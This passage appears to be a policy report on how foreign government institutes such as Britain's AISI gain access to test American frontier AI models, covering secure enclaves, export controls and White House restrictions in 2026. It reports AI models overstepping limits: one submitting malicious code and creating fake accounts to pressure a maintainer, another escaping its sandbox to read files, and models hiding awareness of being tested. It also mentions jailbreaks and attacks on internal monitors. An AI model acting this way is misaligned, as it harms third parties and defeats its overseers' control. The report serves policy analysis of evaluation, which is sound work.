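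Evaluators increasingly want to see inside models. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need this access because models can notice that they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An enclave that only passes questions in and answers out does not address this problem.

None of the three trials combined a very large model, secret weights and a view of the model's internals, as a serious test of an unreleased frontier model would. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a system for such tests, rates the hardware as ready for production, but the part that reads the signals still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented.

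### The RUSI framework

Hardware is one precaution among many. The fullest list comes from the Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce, whose framework Hurel and colleagues published through RUSI in May 2026 after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. It names seven risks:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model
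- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden trigger
- bypassing the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

The framework treats weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of these.

Hurel and colleagues then use a matrix to rate each risk as high, medium or low for each kind of access. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. For theft, for example, permission to read the model's internals is rated high, while ordinary questioning is rated medium because it still allows distillation. Permission to alter the internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall. The ratings are based on expert judgement and published incidents, and the researchers call them indicative.

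The framework covers private evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators or law enforcement, so applying it to a foreign state requires some justification.

The technical controls transfer best to government evaluators. They include enclaves, rooms from which nobody can export data, hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically. The framework makes the developer responsible for all of them, so a company can impose them on a British or Chinese official as it would on a private tester. The framework lists no separate control for model manipulation, but a company can prevent most of it by letting evaluators alter only a copy that the company deletes afterwards.

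Nearly all the procedural and contractual controls are joint responsibilities, and some are harder to apply to governments than to private testers. A company can screen a contractor's staff, but a foreign government is unlikely to let it investigate officials with security clearances. An ally's own vetting might suffice if the company and its home government trust it. Clauses requiring evaluators to destroy data may conflict with a public agency's duty to keep records. The framework would also have evaluators report dangerous dual-use capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, but a state that discovered a new hacking method might prefer to keep it secret. The contractual controls also depend on the company's ability to enforce them against a state.

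The framework assumes that the evaluator is honest and that the danger comes from somebody exploiting the evaluator's access. It lists state-sponsored groups among the main threats for every risk except accidental exposure, but an evaluator from a rival state may work for the same government as the attacker. Training the evaluator's staff to spot phishing emails does not help if their employer wants the weights. The framework needs only modest changes for an ally with a good record, but with a rival, a company could rely on little beyond the controls it can enforce alone.

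### Whether better technology would unlock foreign access

Google DeepMind claims that the method it piloted lets outside organisations test advanced models thoroughly while protecting both security and data sovereignty (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). It considers the method especially important for sensitive tests, including those that government bodies run.

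The Singapore trial gives this some support, since a foreign government's institute tested an American company's model with questions that the company never saw. Keeping the questions secret is a real gain, but Singapore could already have questioned that model through the public interface, so the enclave did not open a model that had been closed. Allied access also did not have to wait for this technology. AISI had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025, when its published enclave trial had involved only GPT-2.

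For a company considering a request, secure hardware mainly makes a leak less likely. It may also make the test more valuable, because a government can use questions it would never send through an ordinary interface. It does little to reduce delay, and could add to it while lawyers and engineers on both sides review the code.

It also cannot hide the findings from the evaluator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would reveal only the final result of a test, but the result alone can be useful to a rival state. The two sides could agree to release less, perhaps only a pass or a fail. The rival would still learn roughly what the model can do, and an evaluator who learned nothing would have no reason to take part.

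A well-tested hardware enclave ought to reassure officials in a company's home government who fear that a foreign institute will steal the weights. The US government is at least interested in such tools. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. But encryption would not help if officials object because they do not want a foreign government to know how capable the model is, or because they want to use access as a bargaining chip.

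A rival state would also have doubts about the hardware, because the chips in all three trials came from American companies, whose certificates it would have to trust. The hardware is therefore likely to help allied institutes first, particularly those that already have ordinary access and want to study a model's internals or ask it classified questions.

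## The American government's hold on American companies

The United States has no licensing system for foreign tests of AI models. The government influences these tests less directly, through its own testing agreements, export controls and requests that companies find hard to refuse. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two models, and the order made no exception for evaluators.

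### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out the Trump administration's policy. It makes recommendations to federal agencies and does not bind companies. It recommends that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers. The plan's reasoning is that American models are ahead, so the dangers they pose now are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) welcomed this part of the plan for recognising that the most powerful systems may pose new security risks.

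The plan also recommends that CAISI look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems that Americans use, and publish research on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. CAISI already had much of this work. The House Science Committee (2026) lists evaluating American and adversary systems among the tasks that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the office when he renamed it in June 2025. Lutnick also told CAISI to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, so the government's main AI tester has a diplomatic job as well.

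The plan names the United Nations, the G7 and the OECD among the international bodies that have proposed AI rules. It says too many of these bodies' efforts have promoted heavy regulation and vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape standards for surveillance. The State and Commerce Departments are to use America's position in such bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence. The administration has since rejected UN governance of AI outright.

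None of this bars a company from letting a foreign government test its models. The plan objects to foreign rules, and an institute like AISI tests models but does not make rules. The plan also calls for American companies to sell AI to allies, who might reasonably want to test what they are buying.

### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign voluntary testing agreements with CAISI, in August 2024, when the office was still the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

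The newer agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may also hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. That is deeper access than most outside evaluators get, but the word "may" leaves the choice to the company.

CAISI cannot fine a company for refusing to sign an agreement, but its parent, the Department of Commerce, also issues export licences through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A company that refuses CAISI may later need a favourable decision from the same secretary.

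The agreements evidently did not give CAISI exclusive access, since AISI went on testing some of the same models.

### How export controls reach a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad. "Technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a product, even if it exists only in a person's head.

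Under the department's regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule exists because people can take what they have learned home with them.

If a British evaluator reads OpenAI's training code at its San Francisco offices, OpenAI may have exported that code to Britain under American law. Whether it needs a licence depends on the technology and the destination. Testing on the company's premises protects the weights from theft, but export law can still apply.

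Sending weights abroad looks more like an ordinary export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its "AI diffusion" rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the outcome as a policy of non-enforcement. The government was therefore not enforcing the only rule written specifically for model weights when the dispute with Anthropic began a year later.

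Querying a model over the internet looks least like an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. On that view, an AISI researcher in London who types questions into a model on an American server needs no licence. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now.

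The Commerce Department can also send a single company an unpublished "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain exports need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters let the government act quickly because it doesn't have to write a general rule first.

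### The June order and the directive to Anthropic

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" got it. The government would also help choose those partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

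The order rules out mandatory licensing of new models and does not mention foreign evaluators, so a company could comply fully and still give AISI access. But if the company counted a foreign institute as a trusted partner, the institute might have to wait 30 days. If an EU evaluation of 20 working days started only after the American review, the two would take about 58 days in total, which is a long time to hold back a finished model.

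Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. The US government, AISI and private testers had spent the preceding weeks looking for ways past Fable 5's safeguards.

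On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

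The directive's terms also covered AISI, which had helped test Fable 5 before its release and now needed an American licence to query it. The order was aimed at foreigners in general, and there is no sign that foreign testing provoked it.

The trouble began when Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to take it seriously. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

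The directive's legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to block exports to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. It also noted that the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, or access to one over the internet as an export.

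If that interpretation stands, the depth of an evaluator's access matters much less legally. The June directive required a licence even for a foreign evaluator who only asked questions. Under the older view, such an evaluator was outside export control, and legal risk arose when the company shared source code or other technology.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to question the directive. Their letter, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), asked what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. They also asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike the directive down.

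Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. He allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the ban.

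The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Mythos 5 was slower to return, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more of its American and international partners.

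Anthropic also promised the US government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, computing power for the evaluators' research, and an advance look at its reports on misuse. It made no such promise to foreign governments, though it hoped the arrangement might become a model for international coordination.

### OpenAI's restricted release

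OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without a government directive. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced that it was releasing the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number of partners at around 20. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

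OpenAI publicly objected that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including "global partners" (fuller statement in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). It called the restriction a short-term step and the fastest route to a wider release, which followed in July.

OpenAI said it favoured wider access, including for foreigners, but it gave the government a say over individual customers. Anthropic had also objected and complied, but under threat of criminal penalties, so its compliance reveals little about its preferences. OpenAI's decision is better evidence of how far an American company will go to accommodate its government. However, OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best models, so the request must have carried some threat even if nobody stated one.

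Both cases concerned customers. If OpenAI would keep paying customers waiting to satisfy the White House, it would probably do the same to a foreign institute, since evaluators usually don't pay for access. A company might still resist harder on behalf of an evaluator whose work it valued.

Defying Washington could be expensive. If a model earns its developer $30 million a day (an invented figure), losing that for the 18 days the export controls lasted would cost $540 million. On the earlier figures, testing by an ally's evaluator brings a net gain of $13 million ($20 million in benefits minus $7 million in costs), so a 2.4% chance of provoking such an order would cancel the gain. A company might therefore decide against the test even if it thinks a ban is unlikely or would be unlawful.

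### White House control of early access

In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate who could use the newest models before their general release. Anthropic had previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of a similar programme, Daybreak. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), both partner lists now needed government approval. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House said that participation was voluntary and that it did not approve companies' releases. The sources' account is plausible because in June Lutnick had attached a list of approved organisations to his second letter and OpenAI had shared its partners' names.

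The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August and met with companies to go through it. The companies at the meeting, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (2026). It was still secret in September.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the developer is supposed to keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials also asked companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release.

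These conditions could keep foreign evaluators out without mentioning them. A company that has to limit its own engineers' access will find it awkward to give a login to an institute in London or Brussels. The institute may have to wait until the review ends, when the company will be eager to launch. But a careful foreign evaluator would also want a nearly final model in a secure environment with good logs. If Washington agreed, both governments could test the model in the same 30 days.

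It is unclear whether Washington would agree. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government might qualify as a trusted partner. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The companies that have seen the framework presumably know, but when one of them turns a foreign evaluator away, outsiders cannot tell whether it is following the framework, responding to a separate request like the reported one in September about British testing, or using Washington as an excuse.

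### The case for American control

The government's first argument for limiting early access is that software takes time to fix. A model like Mythos 5 can find flaws that nobody knew about, and whoever uses it first can repair them or exploit them. Each additional user makes it more likely that an attacker gets the model before the flaws are patched. The June order therefore gives access first to the government and then to partners who can protect critical infrastructure. It also asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

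Officials also want to keep these abilities from adversaries. DW reports that they worry foreign militaries or intelligence services, including Russia's and China's, could use advanced models to exploit software vulnerabilities. Mayer Brown has doubts about the directive but accepts that public information gives this concern a factual basis. Even a loyal allied institute adds to the danger if it has a version without safeguards, because hackers can reach the model by stealing the institute's credentials.

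Both arguments are stronger against foreign customers than against foreign evaluators. Fable 5 had a very large public user base, and a few dozen specialists in London add little risk to that. Testing before release also helps find the weaknesses that alarmed the government in June. American and European hospitals often run the same software, so a British evaluator may find a flaw that an American hospital needs to fix.

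The evaluator's nationality is also a poor guide to the danger in a case like Amazon's, because an American criminal could have used the same technique. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationalities, it could have obeyed the directive by cutting off AISI and its own foreign engineers while leaving that criminal's account open.

### The case against it

Critics in Britain particularly disliked the secrecy. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the American arrangements with those of the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law. Under the June order, a classified threshold determines which models the American government sees first, and outsiders cannot check how officials apply it. RUSI objects that a small group in Washington decides who else may use the models, on terms that allies cannot see. It does not object to governments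 examining models.

Anthropic similarly said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on law and technical facts. It also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

RUSI also worries that, without a shared standard for access, each company negotiates with Washington alone and may value trusted-partner status too much to complain. Anthropic's bargaining position was especially weak because the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. Microsoft had earlier promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. In June, a customer sued over the directive, while Anthropic complied and negotiated.

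The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, calls the result a de facto licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". That description fits what happened in June better than it fits the agreements with CAISI, which companies had been signing for nearly two years before Lutnick's directive. Since June, however, every company has known what may happen if it refuses a request.

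Another objection is that unpredictable cut-offs drive foreigners towards Chinese models. War on the Rocks, a site on defence and foreign policy, argues that these models are now close enough to the frontier, and cheap enough, to be a real alternative. An ally that loses access to an American model overnight has a reason to build its own or to use an open-weight model that nobody can switch off. A shift to open-weight models would also weaken Washington's hold over evaluations, since foreign institutes can test them without anyone's permission.

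Some allies would rather join the American system than leave it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, who wants trusted partners included in the process so that countries apply similar controls together. It also reports that the EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while Washington was restricting their access to frontier models. The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the standards under negotiation in July were meant to clarify who gets access both abroad and at home. If the secret framework does that, allies may eventually have a regular process for getting access.

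### Government evaluators inside the companies

Two proposals from late 2026 would give American evaluators a more permanent role. One is a law for frontier developers that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

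The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes it as one of three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passes it, foreign institutes will face the present arrangements for some time.

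The evaluators in the draft act would work for the American government. An official based in a company's offices can follow a model through training and ask its engineers about a strange result, which no institute could do in a week of remote testing. The company would then learn less from a foreign institute that ran similar tests later. Allies might have to settle for a summary from the American government and trust it, though that government may prefer not to tell them everything the model can do.

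Amodei's proposal leaves more room for foreign evaluators. Lawmakers could allow an institute such as AISI to take part in its outside testing. A law could also state publicly when a company may share a model with a foreign government, which would be a clear improvement on a secret framework. The EU's 20 working days could fit within a 60-day pause if the American tests did not take up the whole period.

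The draft act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The risk of lawsuits would give developers more reason to want outsiders, including foreign evaluators, to find dangerous behaviour before release. But after the Mythos 5 incident at AISI, a developer that could be liable for harm done during someone else's test might refuse to give a foreign institute a model with internet access, or insist that the institute's government pay for any damage.

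## Britain and other allied institutes

Britain's AISI is the strongest example of a foreign government with access to American models. It cannot legally demand access, so it can test an unreleased model only if the developer chooses to share it. In return, the developer gets unusually well-resourced testers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls the institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

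### The 2023 pledges and the first tests

At the AI safety summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and several other developers agreed to let governments test their models before and after release. The agreement was not binding and did not specify how much access the testers would get or for how long.

AISI announced on 5 February 2024 that it had begun testing advanced models before deployment. But that April, Politico reported in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute their forthcoming models. Anthropic had not shared its March models before launching them, and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let AISI test its most capable Gemini models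 before their full release. DeepMind has an American parent company but is based in London, so AISI was hardly a foreign evaluator to it.

Anthropic soon changed course, announcing in June 2024 that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch and had shared the results with the American institute. The British and American governments had agreed in April to test models jointly and to share research, staff and model access. They published a joint pre-release evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Anthropic had launched the upgraded model on 22 October, so the public saw the findings four weeks after the launch, although the company could have acted on them sooner.

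In 2024, then, Washington was a partner in British testing of American models. Its objection in 2026 was a change of position.

### What the companies handed over

The table lists some of the best-documented cases. AISI's reports can appear weeks after the tests themselves.

| Model | What AISI tested | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | joint evaluation with the US institute | before release in October 2024 |
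| OpenAI o1 | joint evaluation with the US institute | before release in December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | alignment | pre-release copy, report in November 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | hacking ability | report in April 2026, newer copy tested by mid-May |
| Claude Mythos 5 | hacking ability, safeguards, alignment, monitorability | before release on 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | nothing before release | released 1 September 2026 |
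| GPT-6 Astra | unsanctioned attacks in simulations, hacking ability | tested in the week of its release, 3 September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | alignment | in the system card for the 9 November 2026 release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | hacking ability | report on 1 December 2026, after release |

AISI's tests of Mythos 5 were especially broad. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of the model, has four sections on AISI's work. They cover the model's hacking ability, the strength of its safeguards, its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and its monitorability (how easily someone reading its reasoning can catch it misbehaving). Besides the version without cyber safeguards, AISI presumably had access to the model's written reasoning, since monitorability would be hard to judge otherwise.

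AISI has also tested models that were still changing. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of Mythos Preview about a month after the model's launch. This checkpoint completed one of AISI's simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A developer that had stopped cooperating at launch would not have learned this from AISI.

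Some of the access went beyond models. In July 2026 AISI described attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, which customers normally never see. Ways to get past a company's own monitoring are sensitive information, so letting a foreign agency look for them suggests a good deal of trust.

AISI's time with a model has ranged from less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to weeks with Fable 5. A week may be enough to run a prepared set of questions, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result or check whether a fix worked.

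The relationships have become more formal but are still not compulsory. AISI describes its security work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. It signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026 to test high-risk capabilities and safeguards. Microsoft signed its agreement with CAISI the same day, so it evidently saw no conflict between American and British testing.

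AISI had assessed about 30 models by the end of 2025 but has discussed far fewer by name, so a model's absence from its website is weak evidence that the developer withheld it. The evidence that Mythos 5.1 was withheld is much stronger, because several outlets reported that AISI had been left out and the institute's director acknowledged it.

### The release of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. The story came from the Financial Times.

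Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 has no section on AISI, although the Mythos 5 card had four. Anthropic still had the new model tested externally, including by the non-profit METR. During external testing, a partner found that the model had exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it low severity.

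AISI could still query the model through Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 and was available to any customer from the day of release. But it lost the chance to report problems before launch, as well as access to Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards. It could not buy that access either, since Anthropic's announcement said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company added that it was working with the American government to reach more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

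The first reports presented AISI's exclusion as Anthropic's own choice. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, wrote that the company had "declined" to let AISI test the model. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. But the announcement mentioned the American government, which suggested that Anthropic's choice was not the full explanation.

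### The request from Washington

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

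A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared models with partners. The official justified this by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. This was a reason for the order of testing, and the official did not accuse AISI of being careless or untrustworthy.

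The claim about every new model is hard to reconcile with the testing of Mythos 5. AISI and the American government both tested that family of models in the weeks before its June release, and there is no sign that AISI had to wait for the government to go first. The official may have meant the August framework, under which the government reviews a model before trusted partners get access. But companies were unsure who counted as a trusted partner, as the title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests.

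AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had lacked access to Anthropic's model. He could do little more, because AISI had no legal right to access and the companies had broken no publicly known contract.

### Refused or delayed

News outlets disagreed about what Washington had asked for. Kelly wrote in ITPro that AISI "won't be granted access" to the new models, and the headline of Saillofest (2026), *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA*, also reports a refusal. Yet both articles go on to describe a request for a delay so that the American government could test the models first. Stan and Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) give the same account at greater length.

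A delay in access that lasts until launch prevents pre-release testing just as a refusal would. Anthropic did not postpone the release of Mythos 5.1 for AISI, so the institute could not test the model beforehand, whatever the company may have intended to share later.

The timing also limited the request's effect on some models. According to Kelly, it covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. By the time Politico's story appeared, AISI could use the ordinary versions of these models, so the request could only affect its access to versions that customers did not get.

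The request may also have reached beyond Britain. Saillofest describes it as putting American government tests ahead of tests by other independent evaluators in general, and gives AISI as an example. If so, AISI drew the attention because it stood to lose the most access.

### The reversal and the return of access

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. According to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and says the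 reversal covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Britain got its access back even though the two governments still disagreed about regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had just promised at the United Nations to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek common safety standards, while Trump argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves.

Anthropic has since resumed working with AISI. It released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four weeks after the reversal. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, lists a section on testing by AISI in the card's alignment chapter. This is better evidence than the Telegraph's report alone because it shows a company acting on the change.

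OpenAI has also given AISI deeper access to its models than customers get. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December, reports that AISI tested both models with their safeguards off. The simulated company network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Both models were already public when the report was published, so its date does not establish that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

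### A natural experiment

Anthropic included AISI in June, left it out in September and included it again in November. Washington's position changed at about the same times, while the company, the evaluator and the model family stayed the same. This makes the episode a kind of natural experiment. The reversal is stronger evidence that Washington's position mattered than a single change would be, since a single change could easily be a coincidence.

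But other things also changed, and the most important was the Mythos 5 incident, which AISI discovered in July. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 about five weeks later, and might well have wanted better security before handing over another powerful model with its safeguards off.

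This explanation also fits AISI's return. The institute published an update on its security improvements on 1 October, ten days before the Telegraph reported the reversal. Anthropic notes that AISI's cyber tests no longer include internet access as standard, as they did at the time of the incident. Either the incident or Washington's request could therefore explain why Anthropic stopped giving access and then resumed, and the order of events is not evidence for one over the other.

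Other evidence favours Washington's request as the main cause. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also misbehaved, yet AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing. Anthropic could also have dealt with the danger by forbidding internet access rather than excluding AISI. Anthropic and AISI later investigated the incident in parallel and published their findings on the same day in October, which suggests that they were still on good terms. There is also direct testimony that Washington made a request, including confirmation from a British official, but no similar testimony that Anthropic excluded AISI over the incident.

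Commercial haste is a weaker explanation, because Anthropic found time for METR and others to test Mythos 5.1 and brought AISI back for Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks later. The size of the upgrade doesn't explain much either, since AISI had tested just a checkpoint of Mythos Preview in May.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to explain. If Washington wanted every new model held back from AISI at the start of September, OpenAI should have withheld Astra. Perhaps American testers had already finished with it, in which case OpenAI was following the policy. The administration may have asked Anthropic first and OpenAI later. Or Anthropic may have been more cautious because it had already lost two models for more than two weeks under the June directive. The request became public only on 24 September, so its timing is uncertain, but Anthropic's statement about coordinating with the government suggests that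 some restriction was in place by 1 September.

A rift between the two governments' testers seems unlikely to explain the request either. AISI and CAISI had published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July, months into the administration's effort to control early access. The objection came from the National Cyber Director's office, which said it was concerned about the security of American systems. Trump and Burnham met in New York two days before Politico's story, but Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier.

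Most likely, Washington's request kept AISI out and the July incident made Anthropic less inclined to argue. The request's role is fairly certain in Anthropic's case and much less certain in OpenAI's.

Even so, the episode does not show that the pressure was especially strong. In the earlier invented figures, a small chance of punishment outweighs the $13 million net gain from an ally's test, so a polite request can stop access that a company values only modestly. The incident could also have stopped access without any request from Washington, if it had raised Anthropic's expected costs from British testing by more than that gain.

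Anthropic included AISI in its next Mythos release, and this return of access matters as much as its loss. If Anthropic had merely wanted an excuse to drop the institute, it could have kept AISI out after 11 October by citing security or lack of time.

### Other allied institutes

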